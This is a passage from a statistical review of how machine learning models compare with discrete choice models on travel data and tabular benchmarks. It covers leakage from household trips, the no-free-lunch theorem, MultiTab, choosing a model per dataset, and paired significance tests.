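Here β_F is the advantage of family F over discrete choice models, whose β is fixed at zero. The list zₘ contains the contextual factors: the region of the survey, the outcome to predict, the number of inputs, the number of possible outcomes and the sample size. The weights γ measure how much each factor raises or lowers the predictive value.

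The team fitted three versions of the model to each of two sets of 2,000 randomly drawn pairs. One set came from their own runs, and the other came from what they call the literature data, 136 results they had collected from 35 earlier studies. Model 1 has only the families, and Model 2 adds the contextual factors. Model 3 adds interactions by giving discrete choice models and machine learning models separate weights, with squared terms, for the number of inputs, the number of possible outcomes and the sample size.

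To judge the fit they used a pseudo-R²,

ρ² = 1 − LL / LL₀

where LL is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual winners. LL₀ is the same sum for a coin toss, which is 2,000 × ln 0.5 = −1,386.3. In the experiment data, LL is −1,293.1 for Model 1 and −790.0 for Model 2, so ρ² rises from 0.07 to 0.43.

| | Literature: pseudo-R² | Literature: winners predicted | Experiments: pseudo-R² | Experiments: winners predicted |
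|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, families only | 0.11 | 65% | 0.07 | 62% |
| Model 2, with context | 0.34 | 77% | 0.43 | 83% |
| Model 3, with interactions | 0.42 | 79% | 0.45 | 84% |

Wang and colleagues concluded from this that context matters more than the choice of model, because adding it improves the fit so much. They also concluded that at least half of the variation in these comparisons is "purely random", because even Model 3 reaches only 0.45. They advise researchers not to declare machine learning superior without a proper statistical analysis.

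### Contests between different datasets

The first conclusion depends on which contests are in the data. Subtracting one entrant's predictive value from the other's gives

x₀ − x₁ = (β_F − β_G) + γ′(z₀ − z₁)

When both entrants in a pair come from the same context, z₀ equals z₁, so the last term is zero and contextual factors have no effect on the winner in Model 2. The large improvement in fit must therefore come from pairs whose entrants faced different datasets or sample sizes. Most pairs were probably of this kind. If the team drew evenly from its 1,394 combinations, only about 7% of pairs shared a context.

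Comparing accuracies from different contexts shows little about which model is better. The multinomial logit averaged 69.2% on the London data, while no model averaged more than 54.4% on American travel modes. A logit tested in London will almost certainly beat a neural network tested in the United States, because London travel is easier to predict. The fitted weights in Model 2 show the same pattern. The weight is 1.10 for being European and 1.75 for each reduction of one in the number of possible outcomes. The data has four travel modes for London and six for the United States, so a London result has an advantage of 4.6, more than nine times the 0.48 for being a neural network.

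Accuracy does vary more with context than with model choice, but this restates that datasets differ a lot in predictability. It does not show that context outweighs model choice when two models are compared on the same data, which is the comparison a user cares about.

The interactions in Model 3 are more relevant because they don't cancel within a context, but they add far less to the fit. The pseudo-R² rises by 0.08 in the literature data and by 0.02 in the experiment data, and some of that comes from the squared terms. The estimates are also too imprecise to show the sample-size reversal. For the experiments, the weight on sample size is 16.7 for discrete choice models, with a standard error of 8.5, and 10.3 for machine learning. Taken at face value, this would mean that discrete choice models gain more from extra data, the opposite of what the rankings show. Because Model 3 gives all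 the machine learning families the same weights, it can't show whether, say, networks gain more from data than forests do.

### How much of the outcome is random

The second conclusion, that at least half of the variation is random, treats the pseudo-R² as a share of variance, but the two are only loosely analogous. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, by Muñoz, Hess (also an author of the travel benchmark) and colleagues (2026), says the pseudo-R² can be interpreted conceptually as the proportion of variation explained. Suppose, however, that the favourite in every contest has a 90% chance of winning, and that a model identifies each favourite and gives it exactly that probability. The model's pseudo-R² would be only 0.53, though few people would call such contests half random. Model 3, with a pseudo-R² of 0.45, predicts 84% of winners correctly.

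Some of the remaining variation is predictable, because the tournament model has one coefficient for each family and so treats two members of a family in the same context as equals. If a family's large network reliably loses to its small one at 1,000 examples, the model still gives each a 50% chance of winning, and the result counts as unexplained variation. Wang and colleagues mention missing contextual factors and an incomplete model as possible reasons for the remaining variation, so "purely random" is a stronger claim than their own discussion supports.

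### Whether machine learning beat the discrete choice models

According to the 2024 abstract, many machine learning models "statistically outperform" discrete choice models. The literature data support this, but in the experiment data with context included, no machine learning family has a significantly positive coefficient. Neural networks come closest, at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.31, and five families are significantly worse than discrete choice models. Without context, neural networks have the only significantly positive coefficient, and it is significant only at the 5% level.

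Six families have significantly positive coefficients in Model 3, but these can't be read as average advantages. Model 3 gives the two groups separate weights for the contextual factors, so the coefficients describe a comparison in which the numbers of inputs, possible outcomes and examples are all zero. In the literature data, the corresponding coefficients in Model 3 are mostly negative. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on Model 2 for interpretation.

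The lack of significance in Model 2 is weak evidence of equality, though. Each contest records the winner but not the margin, and most of the contests were probably between different contexts. An appendix to the same paper has a more informative analysis, an ordinary regression with accuracy as the outcome. It includes 1,388 accuracies from the experiments, and its R² is an actual share of the variance in accuracy.

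| Lead over discrete choice models, in points | Families only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 3.3 (standard error 1.8) | 2.9 (1.1) |
| Boosting | 2.6 (1.8) | 2.2 (1.1) |
| Random forests | 2.6 (2.6) | 2.2 (1.6) |
| R² | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Without context, none of these leads is significant, as the team expected in 2021. With context, the leads shrink slightly, but the standard errors fall by almost 40%, and the leads of neural networks and boosting become significant. The spread that seemed to rule out a ranking came largely from differences between datasets, which affect all families. This result, from the sceptics' own data, is probably the strongest argument against their view.

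However, the regression treats the 1,388 accuracies as independent, although they come from only five datasets and three surveys. If neural networks happen to suit the London survey, this affects dozens of accuracies. The standard errors are therefore likely to be too small for a claim about travel data in general. A sceptic can fairly object that five datasets are too few, but this is a different objection from saying that the accuracies are too spread out.

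### Published comparisons and publication bias

The model families' leads are much larger in the literature data than in the team's own experiments. The table shows the coefficients from Model 2, with asterisks marking those that differ significantly from zero.

| Family | Literature | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 4.63* | −0.14 |
| Random forests | 2.30* | 0.37 |
| Boosting | 1.91* | 0.22 |
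| Decision trees | 1.45* | 0.06 |
| Support vector machines | 1.11* | −1.60* |
| Neural networks | 0.92* | 0.48 |

A coefficient of 4.63 means that bagging should beat a discrete choice model 99% of the time in the same context. Wang and colleagues take the difference between the columns as a sign of publication bias. Researchers may drop comparisons where machine learning does poorly, or journals may prefer those where it wins. The team adds that its own experiments are not free of this bias, because they were also meant for publication.

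Publication bias is a plausible explanation, but another is that some of the earlier studies worked on an easier problem. An appendix to the benchmark describes studies that reached very high accuracy with only a few inputs, including one from 2015 that inferred the mode of travel from recorded speeds. It is much easier to tell from speed whether someone is walking or driving than to predict which they will choose. That study compared random forests, boosting, decision trees and support vector machines, but no discrete choice model. When the tournament compares its random forests with logits from other studies, the forests win because their task was easier. The contextual factors in Model 2 can only partly correct for this.

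### Trips by the same household

A more serious problem is leakage, where information about the test examples gets into the training data. Travel surveys usually record several trips per person. Someone who drives to work in the morning will almost certainly drive home in the evening, and a parent and child may report the same journey. If a researcher splits the data trip by trip, one trip from such a pair may be in the training set and the other in the test set. A flexible model can then memorise the first and predict the second correctly without learning anything general about travel.

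Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, measured how much accuracy depends on how trips are split. An earlier review by Hillel and colleagues had found 13 machine learning studies that used complete travel diaries, and all 13 had split them by trip. Hillel (2020) repeated the analyses of three published studies, once with trips split at random and once with all the trips of a person or household kept together. The table gives the accuracies for the Dutch study, with the same model settings for both splits. In the London study, Hillel tuned the settings separately for each split.

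| Study | Model | Split by trip | Split by person or household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, six-day diary | Random forest | 91.4% | 58.3% |
| | Logistic regression | 57.8% | 57.7% |
| London, one-day diary | Boosted trees | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| | Logistic regression | 73.9% | 73.8% |

The random forest's lead in the Dutch data falls from almost 34 points to less than one. The original Dutch study had also balanced its data by copying trips from the rarer modes. Each public transport trip appeared about six times on average, so exact copies could end up in both the training and test data. In the London study, Hillel also tested the models on a later year of the survey. The boosted trees scored about 75% however they had been tuned, against 73.6% for logistic regression. Most of their nine-point lead on the random split therefore came from the way the data was split.

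The third study used a six-week diary, in which 96% of the trips in a typical test set had a matching trip with the same mode in the training set. Its models also used the recorded duration and cost of each trip, which nobody knows before the trip. After Hillel corrected both faults, the random forest's lead over logistic regression fell from more than 20 points to about three. All three studies use logistic regression to represent discrete choice models. It is close in form to a multinomial logit, though a specialist might have built a better model by hand.

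Leakage fits the pattern in the literature data well. Hillel lists at least five of the 35 studies behind the data as splitting by trip, including the Dutch study, and in all five the winner was a random forest, a boosting model or a decision tree. Tree-based families also have the largest coefficients in the literature. No study has measured how much of the difference between the two columns is due to leakage and how much to publication bias, but correcting only for publication bias would leave the leakage in place.

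The benchmark's own experiments may have the same fault. Wang and colleagues drew trips at random and then ran five-fold cross-validation, and they do not mention keeping each household's trips in the same fold. Their London data come from the survey Hillel used, which has four or five trips per household. The Singapore survey has 11,613 answers from only 2,003 people. In a random sample of 1,000 London trips, few come from a household with another trip in the sample, but in the full survey most do. Any leakage would therefore grow with sample size and could exaggerate how much flexible models gain from more data.

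Leakage probably had a modest effect on the benchmark. Gradient boosting averaged 74.3% on the benchmark's London data, close to the 75.9% that Hillel found without leakage and well below the 83.0% with it. Neural networks also seem less affected by it than forests. In Hillel's Dutch analysis, a small network's accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 60.9% when each person's trips stayed together. So leakage is unlikely to explain all of the large network's rise from 57th to 5th place, though a test with grouped households would settle the question.

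In Hillel's corrected results, the tree-based models still lead in all three studies, but by small margins, mostly between one and three points. The leads in the benchmark's regression are roughly the same size and also favour the tree-based models.

### Newer comparisons of travel choices

Later studies have also found modest leads. Afsari, Varghese and colleagues, in *Promoting Sustainable Mobility*, predicted how 1,688 employees in Rome get to work. A neural network reached 86.6% accuracy and a multinomial logit 83.7%, a gap of 2.9 points. The team ran a paired t-test on the two models' precision (how often a predicted mode is the right one) across five cross-validation folds. They concluded that the network's lead was not significant (t = 2.40, p = 0.074) and that the logit remains a good choice for medium-sized datasets.

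Five folds are very few for such a test. If the published precisions are averages over the folds, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to 8.1 points. That range includes zero, but also a lead big enough to matter to almost any planner, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as a tie. Since all five folds come from the same survey, even a significant result would have applied only to commuters like those in Rome.

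Differences within a model family can be as large as differences between families. *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024) reports 67.6% accuracy for a discrete choice model whose utility formulas a computer learned from the data, against 64.3% for one that experts had designed. That 3.3-point gap is almost exactly the same as the gap between neural networks and discrete choice models in the 2021 averages. In *Hyperparameter Optimisation and Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, Ali (2026) used household diaries from Bandung, Indonesia, and found that tuning alone raised the accuracy of a support vector machine by 11%. The tuned model came first with 58.8%, ahead of a traditional model. A three-point lead for one family can therefore depend on how much work went into each model.

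Tabular foundation models have since produced some much larger leads. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the benchmark, compared two of these models with a multinomial logit in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*. They used Swissmetro, a survey about a proposed high-speed line in Switzerland, and a sample of 10,000 trips from the London survey.

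| Model | Swissmetro | London |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Mitra | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Multinomial logit | 63.7% | 69.8% |

With about 1,500 test cases in each dataset, a lead of 14 points is far too large to come from the chance selection of test cases, and even a lead of 4 points is probably too large. Some of the Swissmetro lead could come from leakage if the same person's answers are in both the training and test sets. The logit was a standard version, and a more elaborate one might have done better.

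The models also differed in how they responded to changes in cost. When Wang, Sun and colleagues raised the cost of one way of travelling in the London data, Mitra's predicted probability of choosing it fell in only 51% of cases. The logit's always fell, because its formula guarantees it. A planner who wants to know what a fare increase would do may therefore prefer the logit despite its lower accuracy. The foundation models predicted choices under present conditions more accurately on both datasets, but a planner who expected their Swissmetro lead to carry over to London would have overestimated it by a factor of three.

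## The case that the winner depends on the dataset

Foundation models beat the multinomial logit by much more on one travel survey than on another, and the large neural network in the travel benchmark beat the logit only on the larger samples. Some researchers conclude from such differences that people should ask which model family does best on data like theirs, not which is best overall.

### Choosing a method for each problem

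The idea goes back to *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a technical report that became a journal article the following year. Rice's model has a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem. The task is to find a rule that picks a good algorithm for each problem.

For prediction models, such a rule s looks at a dataset's traits xⱼ, such as its number of examples, and returns a model. The usual alternative is to take the model b with the highest average and use it everywhere. Over M datasets, the rule gains

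G = (1/M) Σⱼ (accuracy of s(xⱼ) on dataset j − accuracy of b on dataset j)

In the second version of the invented example from the first section, family A scores 62, 73 and 54 and family B scores 50, 75 and 55. Always using A gives an average of 63. A perfect rule for choosing between the families would use A on dataset 1 and B on the other two, for an average of 64, one point higher. A rule that got every choice wrong would average 59. So a selection rule can lower accuracy, and even a perfect one may improve only slightly on a good default.

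*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on simulation studies in statistics, cites the statisticians Strobl and Leisch for the point that looking for the best overall method is "often unrealistic and unhelpful". The alternative is to weigh each method's strengths and weaknesses in different contexts. This still involves averaging, but over datasets of one kind.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

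A famous theorem seems to settle the matter in advance. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the two conditions. Every possible relationship between inputs and outcomes must be equally likely, and the error must come only from cases outside the training data. Then, for any training set d and any algorithms A and B,

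E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

The result needs a suitable measure of error, such as the share of wrong predictions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Every method gets all three predictions right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three and none right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected accuracy of 50%.

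This argument depends entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. Under this assumption, after two tasty breakfasts, a third is exactly as likely as a bad one, so the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) similarly states that for every situation in which a classifier does well on new cases, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly.

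Real datasets don't follow this assumption. If they did, every method would average 50% on tasks with two possible outcomes, but random forests and logistic regression both averaged more than 80% on such tasks in the comparison by Couronné and colleagues. A related theorem for optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its best value, has similarly strict conditions. Igel and Toussaint write in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods do equally well over a finite set of equally likely functions only if shuffling the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. They consider this unlikely for the kinds of problems people actually solve.

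Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, and does not claim that it is true. He adds that showing it to be false is not enough to justify any particular algorithm. Justifying one takes evidence that it suits the problems that occur, and a benchmark can supply such evidence if its datasets resemble those problems.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that each of two models would win on some conceivable problems. It doesn't establish how often those problems come up, so one family could win on every real dataset without contradicting it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* cites the theorem as a reminder that a method with good results in many comparisons may do poorly on a specific dataset. The warning is sensible, but evidence for it has to come from experiments.

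### MultiTab: 196 datasets in overlapping groups

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2025), in *MultiTab*, designed a benchmark to look for such differences. They collected 196 public datasets: 68 with two possible outcomes, 60 with more than two, and 68 that ask for a number. They then sorted the datasets by seven kinds of trait:

- the type of task
- the number of examples
- the share of inputs that are categories, such as occupation, and how many values these take
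- the number of inputs relative to the number of examples
- how unevenly the outcomes are distributed
- how abruptly the outcome changes when an input changes
- how strongly the inputs correlate with each other

For most traits, the comparison covers only the two ends of the scale. The small datasets, for instance, have fewer than 1,000 examples and the large ones more than 10,000. Each dataset belongs to several groups at once.

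The 13 models were a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees and nine neural networks. Among the networks, ModernNCA predicts a case from similar cases in the training data, and T2G-Former learns which inputs to consider together. Lee and colleagues tuned every model for 100 rounds on each cross-validation fold, with ten folds for datasets of fewer than 50,000 examples and three for larger ones.

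They ranked the models by log loss rather than accuracy on tasks with categories as outcomes. Log loss penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability. For tasks with numbers as outcomes, they used a measure of the typical size of the error. On each split, they rescaled the errors so that the best model had 0 and the worst had 1. The table shows the average rescaled errors for five of the models, and lower is better.

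| Group | Datasets | XGBoost | CatBoost | Random forest | T2G-Former | ModernNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 196 | 0.261 | 0.460 | 0.415 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Two outcomes | 68 | 0.196 | 0.522 | 0.377 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| More than two outcomes | 60 | 0.230 | 0.643 | 0.398 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Numbers | 68 | 0.353 | 0.238 | 0.467 | 0.377 | 0.274 |
| Under 1,000 examples | 62 | 0.320 | 0.557 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
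| Over 10,000 examples | 68 | 0.211 | 0.329 | 0.536 | 0.261 | 0.234 |
| Balanced outcomes | 43 | 0.204 | 0.515 | 0.405 | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| Imbalanced outcomes | 61 | 0.218 | 0.596 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.229 |
| Strongly correlated inputs | 59 | 0.303 | 0.438 | 0.400 | 0.347 | 0.234 |
| Weakly correlated inputs | 39 | 0.249 | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.182 | 0.289 |

ModernNCA has the lowest error overall, though XGBoost, T2G-Former and two other networks are statistically close to it. Six of the 13 models have the lowest error in at least one group of datasets. The random forest comes seventh on small datasets and last on large ones.

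For CatBoost, weighting the averages for the three types of task by their numbers of datasets gives

(68 × 0.522 + 60 × 0.643 + 68 × 0.238) / 196 ≈ 0.460

CatBoost has the worst overall score of the 13 models, although it is the best at predicting numbers, because it is the worst at both kinds of classification. Its overall position therefore depends on the mix of tasks. It would overtake ModernNCA only if more than 90% of the datasets involved predicting numbers.

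CatBoost's poor classification scores may have more to do with the scoring than with the data. Lee and colleagues tuned the classification models for accuracy but scored them on log loss. A model can often pick the right outcome and still give badly calibrated probabilities, and tuning for accuracy would not correct this. CatBoost is about as good as LightGBM on TabArena, but in MultiTab its error on tasks with more than two outcomes is more than twice LightGBM's 0.277. A difference between groups of datasets can come from how researchers set up the comparison, so it needs as much scrutiny as an overall ranking.

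### Changes in the size of a gap and changes in the order

Groups of datasets can differ in which model wins or only in how much it wins by. XGBoost's error is 0.007 lower than the random forest's on small datasets and 0.325 lower on large ones. The gap depends heavily on sample size, but XGBoost is ahead in both groups, so a user who cares only about error would choose it either way. The size of the gap matters to someone who would accept a slightly worse model because it is cheaper or easier to explain.

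The order of ModernNCA and T2G-Former reverses depending on how correlated the inputs are. ModernNCA's error is 0.113 lower than T2G-Former's when the inputs are strongly correlated and 0.107 higher when they are weakly correlated. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that correlated inputs repeat much of the same information, which makes similar cases easier to find and so helps ModernNCA, while T2G-Former can more easily identify the informative inputs when they are less correlated. A second measure of correlation gives the same reversal. On correlated data, the error is 0.225 for ModernNCA and 0.252 for T2G-Former, and on uncorrelated data it is 0.326 for ModernNCA and 0.258 for T2G-Former. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on one definition of correlation, though both measures were applied to many of the same datasets.

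Showing that the leader changes between groups of datasets takes more evidence than showing that the gap changes. If model A leads by a wide margin in one group and model B by a tiny one in another, the gap has clearly changed, but B's lead may be due to chance. The claim that users should switch models is convincing only if both leads are too large to be due to chance. By this standard, many of MultiTab's changes of leader are doubtful. On tasks with more than two outcomes, for example, a network called TabR comes first with 0.158 (lower is better), just ahead of T2G-Former's 0.161. On small datasets, most models' confidence intervals overlap.

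### Chance reversals in small groups

Dividing a benchmark into groups leaves fewer datasets for each comparison. Suppose model A is 1 point more accurate than B on average, in every kind of dataset, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, as they did between random forests and logistic regression. In a group of 39 datasets, the size of MultiTab's group with weakly correlated inputs, the standard error of the mean gap is

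6.7 / √39 ≈ 1.07 points

and B will appear to be ahead about 18% of the time. A researcher who looks at 20 groups of this size should expect three or four false reversals.

Real changes in the gap are also hard to detect. With the same spread, the gap must differ by about 3.9 points between groups of 59 and 39 datasets to have an 80% chance of being detected as a change. Combining traits makes detection harder. If sample size and correlation were unrelated, only about 12 of the 196 datasets would be both small and weakly correlated, and the standard error would rise to 1.9 points.

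Grouping the datasets after seeing the results creates another problem, because researchers can keep trying traits and cut-offs until the ranking changes in some group. Those datasets can't then test the grouping, because the researchers chose it to fit them. In a fair test, researchers fix the trait, the cut-off and the expected winner first, and then use datasets that played no part in those choices. Such tests seem to be rare. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* concludes that published comparisons of methods are almost always exploratory, meaning that they suggest hypotheses rather than test ones fixed in advance. One reason is that most studies with real data use only one or a few datasets.

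MultiTab is larger than that, and Lee and colleagues chose traits that often affect performance, so their groups are not arbitrary. But some of their advice depends on very few datasets. They compared ModernNCA with a version of TabPFN that could handle only 42 of the 196 datasets. TabPFN did better on 29 and ModernNCA on 13. The only trait that differed significantly between these two groups was how evenly the outcomes were distributed, and Lee and colleagues concluded that TabPFN is particularly suited to imbalanced data. Because they tested several traits and ModernNCA did better on only 13 datasets, that conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis to test on another benchmark.

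### Separating models from the software around them

Researchers can estimate how much each source of variation contributes to the results, instead of comparing groups. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. An agent's performance depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model access to tools and carries out its decisions. The main data contain 29,923 attempts at tasks, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks.

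The team measured how reliably each benchmark ranks the models. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/T + V_MS/S + V_R/(TS))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is the variance of the model-task interaction, V_MS is the variance of the model-scaffold interaction, and V_R is the remaining variance. T is the number of tasks and S is the number of scaffolds. Task difficulty cancels, as dataset effects do in paired differences.

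Adding tasks reduces only the terms that are divided by T. If V_MS is as large as V_M and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, its reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. Hardy and colleagues found similar limits in the real data. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across all nine benchmarks, the largest possible improvement from adding tasks was about 0.10.

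The same benchmark results can rank complete systems reliably without ranking the models in them reliably. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, each made up of a particular model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Someone choosing a finished system can trust these rankings, but someone choosing a model to use with a different scaffold often cannot. The estimates for models are imprecise because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

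Part of the study supports overall rankings. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the expected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages specific to one benchmark partly average out. The team also compared its adjusted overall ranking with the rankings on four held-out benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a ranking by simple average scores. Three of these four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, a broad average, suitably adjusted, can be informative about new contexts even when a model's advantage depends on the context.

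### Whether a dataset's traits predict the winner

To choose a model by dataset, a user has to know which one will win before testing them all. Zhao and colleagues examined this with TabReliBench, which scores each model on 160 classification datasets, separately for accuracy and for the quality of its probabilities. The best model depends on the measure as well as the dataset. LimiX-2 had the best mean rank for accuracy, TabPFN-3.5 had the best mean rank for the Brier score, and Causilo was best on a measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

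The team described each dataset by 62 traits and tried to predict the results on datasets that it had held out. For this it divided the accuracy of model i on a held-out dataset j into three parts:

Yᵢⱼ = Bᵢ + qⱼ + hᵢⱼ

Here Bᵢ is the model's average on the other datasets, qⱼ is the dataset effect and hᵢⱼ is the interaction. The traits predicted qⱼ fairly well. For example, accuracy was usually low on datasets where similar cases often had different outcomes (rank correlation −0.78). But predictions of hᵢⱼ from the traits were hardly better than assuming that no model had a special advantage on any dataset.

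So the traits helped to predict how hard a dataset would be, but were little help in choosing a model. Zhao and colleagues found that the models' relative advantages on a dataset were fairly consistent across random splits, so chance alone does not explain why the traits were poor predictors of the winner. The winner can depend on the dataset in ways that the 62 traits do not capture. But all 11 models were foundation models, and differences between less similar families might be easier to predict.

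Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested this on the 51 TabArena datasets. An earlier comparison on 176 datasets had linked the gap between neural networks and boosted trees to dataset size and irregularity. Herre and colleagues screened hundreds of dataset traits, correcting for the number of tests. They then held out one dataset at a time, predicted which side would do better on it, and compared this method with always picking the side that won more often on the other datasets.

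| Comparison | Traits that passed the screening | Better than picking the usual winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and trees | None | No |
| Foundation models and all others | One | No |
| TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 | One | Yes |

The trait that helped was how well the columns of a table predict each other. TabICLv2 tended to do better when columns were redundant, and TabPFN-2.6 when they were more independent. Herre and colleagues backed this up with an experiment on artificial data. When they added many columns of independent noise to three useful ones, TabICLv2 lost more accuracy than TabPFN-2.6. When they turned the noise columns into near copies of each other, most of the difference disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers produced the pattern by changing one property of the data.

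The predictive gain for this pair is probably somewhat overestimated, because the team selected the trait using all the datasets, including the held-out ones. The negative results are also inconclusive. Herre and colleagues note that tables may be too varied for general traits to work, or that 51 datasets may be too few to find a stable pattern.

Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks on which recent foundation models win on accuracy about 83% of the time. The benchmark's creators recommend foundation models for datasets with fewer than 44,000 rows and few categorical inputs, and boosted trees for smaller datasets with many categorical inputs. For larger datasets, they recommend boosted trees when there are two outcomes and tuned neural networks when the outcomes are many or imbalanced.

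The blogger assumes that the creators derived the rule from the benchmark's own results. If so, the rule's success on those results is no evidence that it works elsewhere. MultiTab gives some support to part of the rule, because XGBoost has the lowest error in that benchmark on datasets with more than 10,000 examples. But both benchmarks took datasets from OpenML and may share some, and MultiTab's main comparison included no foundation models.

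### What choosing by dataset gains

Herre and colleagues directly compared a rule based on dataset traits with a fixed default. In the two broad comparisons of model families, the rule did not pick the winner more often than the default did. They measured how often each choice was right, not how many points of accuracy it gained.

A rough upper limit in points is possible for random forests and logistic regression, using the mean gap (μ = 2.9) and the spread of differences (σ = 6.7) that Couronné and colleagues found. If the differences followed a bell curve, a perfect rule would improve on always using the forest by

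σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ) ≈ 1.5 points

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a value. The true figure is probably lower, because logistic regression's leads were usually small and some of them came from chance. Even perfect selection would then be worth about half as much as choosing the better default in the first place. A realistic rule would gain less.

Using a default could still cause an important loss on some datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues found that nine of 27 models were significantly better than all others on at least one TabArena dataset. The nine included CatBoost but not RealMLP, which ranked first when TabArena appeared but was among the best models on only two of the 51 datasets. The count may be too high, because the tests treat results from different splits as independent although their training data overlap.

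Analysts who already have their data can use cross-validation instead of a rule based on dataset traits, and it also picks up differences that no known trait captures. Its reliability depends on the number of examples. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 percentage point. The analyst can then usually detect a lead of three points, but not one of half a point. With 100 examples, the standard error is above 3 points, and the average over many similar datasets is likely to be a better guide than cross-validation on the analyst's own data.

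## Whether to test accuracies or paired differences

A model's higher average accuracy over many similar datasets is a good guide only if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. An analyst can judge this by comparing the lead with the spread of each model's accuracies across datasets, or with the spread of the paired differences, which are the differences between the two models' accuracies on each dataset. A lead that looks like chance under the first comparison can be convincing under the second.

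### The standard error with and without pairing

The standard error of the mean gap measures how far the gap in a sample of datasets typically lies from the gap over all the datasets that the sample represents. Suppose that models A and B each have results from M datasets, and that their accuracies have standard deviations s_A and s_B. If each model ran on datasets of its own, the standard error is

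SE (unpaired) = √(s_A²/M + s_B²/M)

If both models ran on the same datasets, the analyst can subtract first and use

SE (paired) = s_d / √M

where s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The three standard deviations are connected by

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B

where r is the correlation between the two models' accuracies across datasets. When easy datasets are easy for both models, r is close to 1 and the last term removes most of the variance. This is the cancellation of dataset effects in another form.

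In Couronné and colleagues' comparison of random forests and logistic regression, the paired differences had about half the spread of the accuracies. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the 2.9-point gap from 1.22 points to 0.43. The gap is significant either way, but a study without pairing would need about eight times as many datasets per model for the same precision.

The unpaired formula treats the two average accuracies as independent. That is correct when the models are tested on separate datasets, but not when they share datasets, because the averages are then correlated.

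### Five travel datasets

The tables in Wang and colleagues' travel benchmark allow a direct comparison of the two formulas. They list the ten most accurate models on each of the five datasets, along with the discrete choice models. Gradient boosting is always in the top ten, so its accuracy can be compared with the multinomial logit's on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Gradient boosting | Multinomial logit | Difference |
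|---|---|---|---|
| Travel mode, United States | 51.30 | 46.57 | 4.73 |
| Travel mode, London | 74.31 | 69.17 | 5.14 |
| Travel mode, Singapore | 55.50 | 52.62 | 2.88 |
| Trip purpose, United States | 59.01 | 52.28 | 6.73 |
| Car ownership, United States | 64.40 | 51.24 | 13.16 |
| Mean | 60.90 | 54.38 | 6.53 |
| Standard deviation | 8.90 | 8.62 | 3.95 |

Dividing the mean gap by its standard error gives the t statistic:

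unpaired: SE = √(8.90²/5 + 8.62²/5) ≈ 5.54, so t = 6.53 / 5.54 ≈ 1.18

paired: SE = 3.95 / √5 ≈ 1.77, so t = 6.53 / 1.77 ≈ 3.69

If the two models were equally good on average, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.27 under the unpaired test and about 0.02 under the paired one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −6.2 to 19.3 points without pairing and from 1.6 to 11.4 with it. The results differ this much because the two models' accuracies have a correlation of 0.90.

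Pairing has a small disadvantage. With five datasets, the paired test estimates the spread from five differences instead of ten accuracies, so t has to exceed 2.78 for significance at the 5% level, compared with 2.31 for the unpaired test. If the two families' accuracies have equal standard deviations, pairing still gives a narrower interval whenever the correlation between them is above about 0.3.

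Removing the car ownership dataset lowers the mean gap from 6.5 to 4.9 points but raises t from 3.7 to 6.2 (p about 0.009). Gradient boosting has its biggest win on this dataset, but including it makes the evidence for gradient boosting look weaker because it raises the standard deviation of the differences from 1.6 to 4.0 points.

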